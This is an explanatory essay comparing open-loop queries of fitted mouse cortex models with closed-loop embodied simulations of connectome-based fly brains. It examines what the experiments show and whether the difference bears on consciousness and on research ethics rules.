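# Open-loop queries and closed-loop embodied running of neural models: does the difference matter for consciousness, and could rules depend on it?

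## Two ways of running a model of a brain

A neural model is a computer program that calculates how nerve cells respond to outside signals and to one another. Researchers can run such a program in two ways. They can choose its inputs beforehand and record its outputs, or they can connect it to a simulated body in a simulated world, so that its outputs move the body and the movement changes its next inputs. Theories of consciousness differ on whether the second arrangement would bring a program any closer to having experiences. If it would, that might one day be a reason for laws or research ethics codes to treat the two differently.

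A model of mouse vision is an example of the first way. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. They then tested it on other material, including dots that flashed for 300 milliseconds at random places on a screen. For each dot, the network predicted the activity of every recorded neuron, and the team compared these predictions with the same neurons' activity in the living mice. The network's predictions did not affect which dot came next.

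Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an example of the second way of running a brain model. The company connected an existing model of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a physics simulation of a fly's body. The simulated fly follows taste cues towards food. When virtual dust collects on it, it stops to groom itself, then walks on and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program computes the brain model's response to the current sensory input, turns a few of the model's outputs into motor commands and moves the body. The body's new situation then determines the next sensory input.

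### Fitted models and wired models

The mouse and fly models differ in how they were built as well as in how they run, and the two differences are easy to confuse.

The mouse model is a fitted cortex model. It starts as a general-purpose artificial network whose connection strengths have no biological meaning, and training adjusts those strengths until the predicted activity matches the recorded activity as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues trained their model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses from eight mice. The units inside the core do not represent particular cells, but a readout at the last stage translates their activity into a prediction for each real neuron. People often call a model like this a digital twin, but Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, a review of simulated animal bodies and their controllers, keep the term for a model of one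 particular animal that is continually updated with new measurements.

The fly model is based on a connectome, a wiring diagram of a nervous system that anatomists reconstruct from microscope images of very thin slices. Each unit stands for one real neuron, and each connection stands for synapses found in the tissue. The units are simple. Each adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away over time, and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not whether a neuron excites or inhibits the others. Modelers infer that from the chemical it probably releases.

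*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. By these definitions, the fitted mouse model is a simulation. The fly model is closer to an emulation but still far from one, because its neurons and synapses are simplified and its transmitters are guessed.

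Both kinds of model can be run either way. Before Eon Systems gave the fly brain model a body, its original builders had stimulated its sensory neurons directly and reproduced the activity behind feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the two ways of running as two tests for any brain model. One test compares the model's predictions with recorded activity that its builders held back from it. The other puts the model in a simulated or robotic body and compares its behaviour with the animal's.

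### The loop in symbols

A few symbols make the difference exact. Let x(t) be the model's state at time step t, meaning everything it keeps track of, such as voltages or the activity of hidden units. Let u(t) be the input it receives at that step and y(t) its output. Then almost any model of this sort has the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule that updates the state and g is the rule that reads an output from it.

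In open-loop use, somebody fixes the whole series of inputs u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on before the run begins, so nothing the model outputs changes what it receives next. In closed-loop use, the inputs come from a simulated world that the outputs have already altered. If w(t) is the state of that world, body included, two more rules complete the circle:

w(t+1) = h(w(t), y(t))

u(t) = s(w(t))

The rule h covers the physics, and s covers the senses. Both contain an engineered mapping, called the interface rule, that sets how strongly a given neuron's firing turns the body or how strongly sugar on a leg excites a taste neuron. An output y(t) changes the world at t+1, which changes the input u(t+1). That input changes the state at t+2 and the output that follows from it.

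The rules f and g are identical in both uses. What changes is where u comes from, and f contains no term for that.

Whether a use is open-loop depends on where the inputs come from, regardless of what they describe. The mouse model receives the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed as well as the video. Its use is still open-loop, because these measurements were recorded beforehand and the model's predictions cannot change them.

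Closing the loop can also take more than one step. Wang-Chen and Ramdya distinguish two loops, one inside the other. Putting a neural model into a simulated body closes the inner loop, in which the nervous system senses the body's own movements. Closing the outer loop requires surroundings that the body can explore, with things in them to see or smell. Timing matters too, since Eon's brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, and between exchanges the brain model works from the last sensory input it received. The company acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours. One could even describe the whole run as a long series of very short open-loop queries, in which each output helps determine the next input.

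### Five properties that usually travel together

"Closed-loop embodied running" covers at least five properties that occur together in a living animal but can be separated in software. For each of the five, we can describe a system that has it and lacks the other four.

| Property | What it means | A case with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Connections inside the model make later activity depend on its own earlier activity | A recurrent cortex model with frozen connection strengths that receives a fixed video clip and starts each clip from a blank state |
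| State carried between queries | Activity or memory variables survive from one query to the next | A network with one-way connections that reads the last thirty video frames from a store which nobody empties between clips |
| Feedback from output to input | The model's outputs alter its later inputs | A one-way network whose response to one picture determines which picture a program shows it next |
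| Virtual body | A physics simulation supplies limbs, joints and contact forces | A simulated body that plays back an animal's recorded movements |
| Plasticity | Connection strengths change lastingly while the model runs | A one-way network that adjusts its connections as it works through a fixed list of pictures |

Only the first two entries are hard to tell apart. A recurrent model always carries its state from one moment to the next within a query, but that state is kept for the next query only if the person running the model doesn't reset it. In practice, this difference can be very small, perhaps one line of code.

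Laboratories routinely simulate a body without feedback. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe researchers who film an animal, impose the recorded movements on a simulated body and calculate the forces that must have acted inside it, which are hard to measure directly. This doesn't require a neural model. Feedback without a body is also familiar. To find the picture that most excites a model neuron, researchers can have a program repeatedly alter a picture based on the neuron's response. The model's outputs therefore affect its later inputs, even though no one would call any part of the setup an animal.

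Plasticity overlaps with memory, since changed connections also outlast a query. But an experimenter can separate the two by wiping the activity and leaving the connections alone, or by freezing the connections and letting the activity run on. Zanichelli and colleagues grade plasticity on a scale that runs from a completely static network, through short-term changes and rules that depend on spike timing, to connections that grow and disappear. Eon's fly is near the bottom of this scale. The company says plasticity and learning are largely missing, along with hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. The most obvious example of closed-loop embodied running therefore largely lacks one of the five properties, and anyone who thinks the fly is more likely than the mouse model to have experiences needs to explain which of the other four makes it so.

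### Consciousness, sentience and why they would matter

Consciousness here means subjective experience of any kind, so a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and seventeen other philosophers and scientists (2023) explain the word with examples because they think a stricter definition is hard to give. Seeing a screen, hearing birdsong and feeling an itch are conscious experiences, while the brain's regulation of hormones and its storage of an old address that nobody is currently recalling are not. Sentience is narrower, because it covers only the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A system whose experiences were all neutral would be conscious without being sentient. A system can also have senses that detect its surroundings without experiencing anything, so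 the taste inputs of Eon's fly are no evidence that it experiences the taste of sugar.

Sentience has the more obvious moral importance. If a model can suffer, researchers can wrong it, and part of the appeal of these models is that researchers may do things to them that they could not do to an animal. Wang-Chen and Ramdya cite a study of a lamprey-like swimming model in which the experimenters could simulate cutting the spinal cord, a procedure that ethical rules constrain in real animals. Wang and colleagues value their cortex model because it permits practically unlimited experiments, even after the original tissue is gone. If such a model were sentient, researchers would have to justify much of that freedom. Protecting a program that feels nothing would also be a mistake, because it would limit what researchers could learn and might send some of them back to experimenting on living animals.

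How much moral standing follows from consciousness alone is disputed. In *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, Simon and Long treat consciousness and moral standing as separate questions, noting that fish might well be conscious while their moral standing is still debated. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) connects the two more closely, proposing graded duties of protection that depend on how much evidence of consciousness a system shows.

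### The assumption that the right computation is enough

A computer model of a brain could be conscious only if something other than living tissue can be. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs it. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt a slightly stronger version as a working hypothesis, on which the right computation is both necessary and sufficient. They do so largely because it lets researchers investigate whether machines could be conscious. In support of computational functionalism, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a person whose neurons surgeons replace one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, so it seems implausible that their experience would fade or alter drastically without their noticing.

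Many people reject the assumption, which *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes as mainstream but certainly not the consensus. In *Consciousness and AI*, Butlin (2026) presents biological naturalism as the main rival. It holds that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Integrated information theory is another rival, and it ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor specifically biological. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* raises the more practical doubt that, even if functionalism allows conscious machines in principle, people may be unable to judge that a particular machine is conscious.

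For a biological naturalist, the contrast between the mouse model and the fly model has little to do with consciousness, because both run on ordinary computers and neither is alive. The contrast is more interesting if computation can be enough for consciousness, in which case two details of the functionalist view matter. First, the view concerns the algorithm, the steps a system takes from state to state. Butlin, Long and colleagues stress that two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different algorithms, and so may differ in consciousness. Even very accurate predictions of a mouse's neural activity therefore do not show, on their own, that a fitted model computes as the mouse does.

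Butlin, Long and colleagues define an algorithm by the transitions a system is disposed to make, including its inputs and outputs. Closing the loop leaves a model's f and g unchanged, so its dispositions stay the same too. A functionalist who wants to say that closing the loop matters seems to have two options. They could point to the states the model actually passes through, which may well differ when its inputs depend on its outputs. Or they could say that the system in question includes the body and the world as well as the model, and that the relevant computation runs through all of them.

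Because there is no agreed theory of consciousness, Butlin, Long and colleagues take several scientific theories and derive from them a list of fourteen indicators, features that the theories would require of a conscious machine. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously one should take the possibility that it is conscious. Their follow-up paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the indicators as a way to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the follow-up also argues for extending the method to theories outside computational functionalism. However, the evidence behind the theories comes mostly from humans and other primates, and Butlin concedes that this evidence seems unable to settle how closely a machine's version of a feature must resemble the brain's to count.

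## Cortex models fitted to recordings and queried with images

The mouse vision model of Wang and colleagues has some features relevant to theories of consciousness. It contains recurrent connections, keeps a state from one video frame to the next and predicts the activity of thousands of cortical neurons. Whether these features resemble the brain's closely enough to count depends on where they are in the program and what they do there, which is easiest to see by following one query from start to finish.

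### From a video frame to a predicted neuron

The full input to a query is a video plus the pupil position, pupil width and running speed measured in a mouse that watched it. Four modules process this input.

The perspective module estimates what reached the animal's retina, because the same frame falls on a different part of the retina whenever the eye moves. A small network converts the pupil's position into a rotation of the eyeball. The module then traces a ray from each point of a model retina to the monitor and takes the brightness where the ray lands.

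The modulation module accounts for the animal's general state, such as how alert it is. At every frame, it combines its previous state with the animal's running speed, pupil width and the rate of change of that width, and passes eight numbers to the core.

The core contains most of the model's capacity. Its first part applies three-dimensional convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the height, width and duration of the video and respond to patterns such as an edge moving left. Signals travel only forwards here, and the filters cover only present and past frames. The second part is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a standard design that keeps a running memory and learns when to overwrite it. If C(t) is the memory at frame t and H(t) is what the network passes on, then

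C(t) = F(t) × C(t−1) + I(t) × G(t)

H(t) = O(t) × tanh(C(t))

G(t) is new material that might enter the memory. F, I and O are gates, numbers between 0 and 1. F sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, I sets how much new material it adds, and O sets how much of the result it outputs. The network calculates G and the gates from the current input and its own previous output, H(t−1). This makes it recurrent in the sense used here, though whether an LSTM's recurrence is the kind that matters for consciousness is a question for recurrent processing theory.

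The readout module turns the core's features into predictions for particular cells. For each neuron it takes the core's 512 features at one place in the visual field, h(t), multiplies each by a weight fitted for that neuron, adds them up with a constant b and takes the exponential, which keeps the answer positive:

r(t) = exp(w · h(t) + b)

The result r(t) is the neuron's predicted activity at that frame, and the query ends there.

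Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, including the eight whose responses they used to train the core. To model a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the other three modules. The digital twins of two mice can therefore contain the same recurrent network. If anything in such a model had experiences, it would be odd to call them the experiences of one particular mouse.

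### Borrowed behaviour and silent neighbours

A living mouse produces its own running, eye movements and changes in pupil width, whereas the model only receives recordings of them and has no output that could make anything run or look elsewhere. The recordings also contribute little to the model's accuracy, which fell by 2.3 percent when the team removed the perspective module and by 2.8 percent when they removed the modulation module.

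The predicted neurons also have no effect on one another. In the readout equation, r(t) depends only on the core's features, and no equation in the model takes r(t) as an input. In the notation of the previous section, the neurons belong to the output y, and the state x consists of the core's memory and features. Silencing one predicted neuron would therefore leave every other prediction unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in the connectome model of the fly can change the activity of all the cells downstream of it.

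This isn't true of every model fitted to recordings. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a recurrent network of 1,500 units, each fitted to a neuron recorded in one of six areas of the mouse cortex. The network is meant to predict what happens when experimenters use light to switch neurons on or off, so its units have to influence one another. A theory that requires interaction between neurons might therefore distinguish between two fitted cortex models even if researchers ran both open-loop.

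The model of Wang and colleagues predicts neural responses very well. To score it, they correlate its predictions with a neuron's recorded responses, averaged over repeated showings of the same stimulus, and divide by the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability would allow, so a perfect model would score 1. The median score was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session, for the MICrONS mouse, named after a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one animal and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. In tests on three other mice, the model also reproduced the preferences of individual neurons. Among neurons that responded strongly to edges at a particular angle, the model's estimate of that angle differed from the one measured in the living cell by a median of 4 degrees.

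All of this evidence comes from what Wang and colleagues call "passive viewing conditions". Each mouse watched films on a monitor with its head held still. It could run on a treadmill, but running did not change the film. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, mentions that the films included *Mad Max*, because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system. Even the living animals were therefore in something close to an open loop, although their eye movements still shifted the picture on the retina.

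It is harder to tell whether the model keeps anything from one query to the next. Wang and colleagues specify how its memory passes from frame to frame, but not when it is reset. They trained the model on clips of 70 frames, or 2.33 seconds, so training did little to make it hold information for much longer. In the example supplied with their code, the user passes in a three-second video (a second each of black, grey and white) and gets back the neurons' responses. The user supplies no state from an earlier query, and no running speed or pupil data. This is consistent with a model that starts afresh each time, but the program could also keep its state internally between calls. Anyone who thinks persistent state matters for consciousness would have to check each model's code.

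### How much of the inside resembles cortex

In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model reaches its predictions the way a mouse's brain does. They studied the model's units as a physiologist studies cells, presenting moving gratings and flowing patterns to the version that Wang and colleagues released, which adds an attention mechanism to the LSTM. They then compared each stage of the model with recordings from the mouse retina and V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

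The recurrent module was the most similar to V1, with an average score of 0.53 across four standard similarity measures. None of the listed convolutional layers scored above 0.32. The final output scored only 0.48, even though it is the part that training fits directly to neurons.

Bertram and colleagues also traced how the activity of a whole population changes while a stimulus plays. In the living retina and V1, the paths for different stimuli form separate, tube-like bundles. In the last convolutional layer of the model they examined, activity at first rises whatever the stimulus. Tubes appear from the recurrent module onwards, but they are more tangled than the biological ones, and the paths inside them cross less often. Noise in the animal recordings might account for some of the extra crossings in the biological data, but Bertram and colleagues doubt that it explains all of them, because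 noise should have blurred the earlier parts of the paths as well. They conclude that the model is only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

They also criticise the readout, which achieves its accuracy by combining many highly specialised features. They found no such sharply separated groups in V1. They suspect that the stages after the recurrent module mainly fit the data and add little that resembles biological computation.

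These results come from one model and a narrow set of stimuli, and researchers disagree about how far to trust similarity scores. One of the four measures gave the first convolutional layer a high score that Bertram and colleagues regard as a mistake. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They could use a neuron's readout weights to identify which of four visual areas it came from with 68 percent accuracy (25 percent by guessing) and which of eleven anatomical types it was with 32 percent accuracy (9 percent by guessing). The training data contained no anatomy, so the weights must reflect something real about the cells.

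But a model can contain information about a cell without containing a working copy of it. This model's structure is awkward for a functionalist because its most cortex-like part is a recurrent core whose units don't correspond to particular neurons, and the part with a separate output for each neuron mostly converts the core's activity into predicted responses.

### A loop that runs through the laboratory

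Some experiments with fitted cortex models are already called "closed-loop", but in a different sense. Bai compares the digital twin to a flight simulator. A real flight simulator is a closed loop because the pilot's actions change the view. In Bai's comparison, though, the scientist is the pilot and the mouse's cortex is the aircraft. Scientists could run millions of experiments on the model at once and then try the most promising ones on a living brain.

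In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019) developed a systematic way of doing this. In an inception loop, researchers first record how a mouse's neurons respond to natural images and train a network to predict those responses. They then use the network to design an image that should excite a chosen neuron as much as possible. Finally, they show the image to the same mouse and check whether the living neuron responds as predicted. In *Inception in visual cortex*, an earlier account of the method, Walker, Sinz and colleagues report that the designed images drove their target cells significantly better than comparison images. Researchers still use the method. For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they showed mice 5,100 photographs and then used designed images to investigate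 which changes to a picture a given neuron ignores.

The loop here passes through a model, a design program, a living animal and a team of scientists, and each circuit involves a round of recording and training. The model's outputs change what the mouse sees. They also change the model's later inputs while the program is adjusting its picture, but each adjusted picture is a separate query. The network that Walker and colleagues used did not model timing, so it had no state to carry from one picture to the next. Nothing in the loop corresponds to a creature that moves and senses the result. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of the field, applies the term "closed-loop" to experiments of this type, so a reader who sees the term in a paper on cortex models needs to check what the loop passes through.

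### OmniMouse, a model that can also predict behaviour

The model of Wang and colleagues has no behavioural output, so it is a poor candidate for a body. The newer *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) is a better one. It used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The mice watched films and artificial patterns. They also saw photographs, a very clear example of open-loop stimuli, each shown for 500 milliseconds after a blank of 300 to 500 milliseconds.

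OmniMouse is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, and it processes data in two-second windows. During training, the team hid parts of each window, using 119 masking patterns, and had the model fill them in. The same model can therefore predict neural responses from video, forecast a second of neural activity from the second before, or estimate the mouse's running speed and pupil behavior from neural activity. It has no LSTM or other running memory, so one window affects the next only if someone carries information over.

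The version with 80 million parameters in its main network forecast neural activity with a correlation of 0.25, or 0.34 when it also received the video. These are raw single-trial correlations, not adjusted for the neurons' own variability, so they can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' scores. The model's estimates of running speed had a correlation of 0.75 with the real speed, but this depended heavily on the amount of data. A smaller version that learned from only eight recording sessions reached 0.44, which was worse than two specialised methods with the same data.

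### Closing the loop with a virtual corridor

OmniMouse can estimate running speed, so someone could connect it to a virtual corridor in which the estimated speed moves the viewpoint and the model receives the new view as video.

1. Start with a second of recorded activity, running speed and pupil data from a real mouse, along with a second of corridor video.
2. Assume that the running speed and the pupil stay as they are for the next second, and draw the corridor as it would then look.
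3. Have the model forecast the next second of neural activity from all of this.
4. Hide the running and pupil data, and have the model estimate them from the two seconds of activity.
5. Move the viewpoint at the estimated speed, redraw the corridor, drop the oldest second and repeat, with the forecast in place of the recording.

If p is the position in the corridor, v the estimated speed and k a constant that the engineer chooses, the world's update rule is simply

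p(t+1) = p(t) + k × v(t)

The constant k is part of the interface rule, and the persistent state is the two-second window that the surrounding program keeps and refills. This arrangement would feed output back into input, but its "body" would be a single number, with no limbs or contact forces, and its connections would never change.

The second step could spoil the whole design. In every training pattern that Willeke and colleagues list for forecasting from past activity alone, the model also received the animal's running and pupil data for the full two seconds, including the second it had to forecast. A closed loop doesn't yet have the data for that second, so the engineer has to guess them. The guessed running speed then influences the forecast from which the model estimates speed, so the loop might just return the guess. Shorter steps would make each guess more accurate but wouldn't remove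 this circularity. A more convincing version would probably need retraining the model to forecast activity without any information about future behaviour.

OmniMouse can estimate running speed because activity in a mouse's visual cortex varies with running, but the commands to the legs come from other parts of the nervous system that the model doesn't include. Closing the loop would therefore mean using a side effect of running as its cause. The 1,500-unit model of six cortical areas would suit a closed loop better in this respect, because it includes the motor area for the tongue and jaw, and its builders read jaw movements from its activity. In the experiment behind it, mice licked a spout for water, so a simulated lick could deliver simulated water.

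Even a well-designed corridor would put OmniMouse in conditions where nobody has measured its accuracy. Willeke and colleagues estimated running from recorded activity, whereas the loop would use the model's own forecasts. Errors in each forecast would become part of the next input, and with correlations of 0.25 to 0.34 for a single second, they could build up quickly. Every change of speed would also change the view, whereas the mouse's running had no effect on the film in the training data. Living cortex has signals that arise only when an animal controls what it sees. Willeke and colleagues note that their behavioural data cover only spontaneous activity and may not carry over to more complex behaviour.

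The model might still work. *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* describes experiments in which researchers connected an artificial network to the brains of non-human primates, so that each could influence the other. The researchers simulated the combined system, in nearly every case using only the brain's spontaneous activity and its responses to open-loop stimulation. The simulation matched the timing of activity in the closed loop well. The interaction was much simpler than a mouse running down a corridor, and the team ran the simulation after the experiments, but the result shows that open-loop measurements can sometimes be enough. For OmniMouse, the direct test would be to record from mice in a real version of the corridor, with the view tied to their running, and see whether the model's activity still matches theirs.

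## Connectome models run in a simulated body

A connectome model is easier to put in a body than a fitted cortex model like OmniMouse, because its units stand for identified neurons. An engineer knows when a taste neuron on a fly's leg ought to fire, and roughly what the body should do when a neuron that makes flies turn left fires. But someone still has to write the interface rule, and much of the dispute over simulated flies is about how much of the behaviour comes from that rule.

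### One cycle of Eon's fly

Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body in a loop that runs in 15-millisecond cycles. For example, when virtual dust collects on the simulated fly, the program excites touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae in the brain model and calculates how the rest of the network responds. Some of that activity reaches descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. The program reads a few of these neurons. If the ones for antennal grooming are active, it sends a grooming command to a controller, which works out the joint movements. The physics engine then moves the body, and the next cycle begins.

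The other behaviours work in the same way. Two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, a third sets its forward speed, and a motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon compares using so few to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The brain model steers the body, but existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking.

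Eon acknowledges other limits. A separate model of the fly's visual system, covering 64 cell types, calculates responses to input from the simulated eyes, and the program copies them into the brain model. The company calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. An approaching object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape behaviour. The model also largely lacks internal states and learning, so hunger and past meals don't affect how the fly responds to food. Eon also says it chose the links from neurons to movements by hand and somewhat arbitrarily.

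### The objections to an "uploaded animal"

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless announced the fly as "a real uploaded animal". When The Verge questioned him for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he stood by the claim and added that he and his colleagues think the fly is conscious "in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. This is weak evidence of consciousness, because senses can work without any experience, and sight, one of the three he named, has almost no effect on the fly's behaviour.

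In the same article, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, rejected the phrase "uploaded animal". He said Eon is aiming at whole-brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal. His objection would apply even to a perfect brain model. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said a team like Eon's might at best have uploaded some of the fly's mind. It is also unclear which fly's mind that would be, since the parts of the simulation come from several animals.

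The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* disputes the evidence instead. The foundation supports the goal of brain emulation and promotes research on it. It argues that a body already programmed to balance, walk and groom hides the brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a neat step. It calls this a "puppet effect". The simulated world may also hide mistakes if it offers only one sensible action at a time. The foundation also points out that the glowing neurons in Eon's video belong to the visual model, while the other brain model triggers the behaviour. If so, the activity on display had very little to do with the fly's walking and eating.

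According to the foundation, even a random signal generator could look like a fly in such a body. It did not test this, but a simple test would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the fly still behaves like one. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga similarly saying that any random network connected to this body might produce a walking fly. He said that without more detail from Eon, nobody can tell whether its model is more accurate than a random one. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and the lead author of the original brain model, partly agreed and said he might prefer to call the fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

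### Scrambled wiring and replayed commands

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the comparison with their own fly model. They built a network of 172,433 simple neurons from a wiring diagram of both the brain and the nerve cord of a female fly. They kept the parameters Shiu's team had published and trained neither the network nor the interface.

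They first ran the model without a body, stimulating 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. Seven behaved as the team had specified in advance and stopped doing so when the wiring was scrambled. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, and adding bitter input suppressed it. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target neuron's input synapses. These tests were all open-loop, and they already show a good deal about what the wiring can do.

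The team then connected the network to a simulated body, and the two exchanged signals every 50 milliseconds. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total, most of them behind walls. On average, the flies reached 95 percent of the sources. The team also scrambled the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect but connected to different neurons. Flies with the scrambled network reached only 18 percent. On its face, this answers the objection that any network would perform as well.

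What the result means depends on how the flies steer. The important part of the network is the mushroom body, a region of the insect brain involved in learning about smells. Activity in some of its output neurons drives a living fly towards an odour, and activity in others drives it away. In each 50-millisecond cycle, the program counts the spikes A from the approach neurons and B from the avoidance neurons and calculates

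v = (A − B) / 37.35

with v limited to between −1.5 and 1.5. The program also compares the odour on the two sides of the head. From the difference it calculates a number e, whose size |e| runs from 0, for no difference, to 1. When v is positive, it multiplies the strides of the legs on the side with more odour by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

but never by less than 0.3. Shorter strides on one side turn the fly to that side, so it heads for the odour. When v is negative, the program shortens the strides on the other side and the fly turns away.

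The intact network produced an average v of 1.41. At |e| = 1, this pushes the multiplier down to its limit of 0.3, so the fly turns hard. The scrambled network's average of 0.11 gives a multiplier of 0.91, so the fly barely turns. But the number e, which represents where the odour is, goes straight from the arena to the legs without passing through any neuron. The rule is also very sensitive. Under its published formula, a difference of 0.3 percent between the two sides brings |e| to 0.98.

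Minnick and colleagues then tested whether the simulated flies still needed sensory input once the right leg commands existed. They recorded the commands from each run, rotated the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands to the body without using the network. In these output replays, the flies reached an average of 2.0 percent of an arena's food sources, compared with 94.0 percent for flies that started in the same rotated direction with the loop closed. Without the rotation, the body would presumably have retraced much of its old path and found much of the same food. The experiment therefore tests whether the simulated fly can correct for a change in starting direction, and the closed-loop results clearly show that it can.

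An output replay doesn't show where the correction happens, though, because it cuts every kind of feedback at once, including the odour comparison that bypasses the network. It also doesn't show whether the network's own activity would differ without the loop. An input replay, which feeds the network its recorded sensory input, could test that.

### Activity that outlasts its cause, and learning

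Minnick and colleagues also have results on two properties that a closed loop doesn't supply by itself: persistent state and plasticity.

The persistent state appeared before the network had a body. In a living fly, a given odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the model, either of two test odours activated 68 percent. When the team stopped all input from the smell receptors, 67 percent of the cells kept firing. When the team started the network from silence and gave it no input, none fired. A weak input was enough to start the activity, which then continued without it. What the network does at a given moment therefore depends on whether something stimulated it earlier.

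This persistent activity is probably a mistake in the model, though it looks like a crude memory. Minnick and colleagues traced it to a group of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the fly's brain. In living flies these cells excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses, which the wiring diagram doesn't record. The model instead treats all their chemical synapses as excitatory at full strength, so the circuit keeps itself active. After the team reduced the strength of these synapses to 15 percent, only about 4 percent of the Kenyon cells fired without input. Under a theory that counts persistent activity in itself towards consciousness, the less realistic version of this fly would therefore score higher.

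For the learning experiment, the team allowed some connections from Kenyon cells to the output neurons to weaken. The program kept a short-lived record of which Kenyon cells had just fired. While a reinforcement signal was on, it selected the connections from those cells to whichever output neurons were firing, and it weakened them at the end of each six-second episode. The loop was closed throughout, so the simulated fly's own path determined what it smelled. After six episodes with the odour and the signal together, v had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies walked to the odour before training, but none did afterwards, and they typically came no closer than about 20 millimetres.

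But the flies learned the same avoidance when the team gave the reinforcement without the odour. The self-sustaining activity kept the Kenyon cells firing either way, so their connections still weakened. In the version with the reduced synapses, reinforcement alone had almost no effect, and only pairing it with the odour made the flies turn away, as in ordinary associative learning.

The flies' new avoidance of the odour also depended on the interface rule. Minnick and colleagues repeated the training with v calculated from the total activity of all the output neurons, which can't be negative. At least 19 of the 20 trained flies still walked to the odour, although their synapses had weakened in the same way.

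Neuroscientists call v the valence, a word philosophers also use for how good or bad an experience feels. Here v is a difference between two spike counts, and the program switches on the reinforcement signal without any activity in the model's dopamine neurons, so a negative v is not evidence that the simulated fly dislikes the smell.

### The rebuilt loop

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the odour-finding loop from its published description to see what made it depend on the wiring. The table gives the average number of odour sources reached, out of 32.

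| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Scrambled network | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk, no network | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Intact network, odour rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Intact network, v fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Scrambled network, v fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, v fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

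The rebuild is not an exact copy. Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the description, such as the layout of the arenas, and the intact fly's score differed from the original by more than the 15 percentage points set beforehand as the limit. But the pattern is the same, and the results in the lower half of the table are hard to dismiss. With the odour rule off, the intact network still produced its full valence, but the fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and v fixed at 1, a fly with scrambled wiring or no mushroom body did as well as an intact one.

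Muñoz Arias concludes that the network affected navigation only through a single number. That is slightly too strong for the whole loop, since the leg motor neurons also set stride length and other neurons help the fly turn away from walls. But the evidence supports it for finding odours, and some of the best evidence is in the original paper. In a smaller arena with three odour sources, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and held v at 1.44, and the fly found all three every time. When they held v at 0, an intact fly walked normally but found none.

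The number also hardly varied. In all 180 intact runs, the mushroom body's output neurons averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per cycle. The network in effect supplied a steady signal to approach, and the hand-written rule set the direction.

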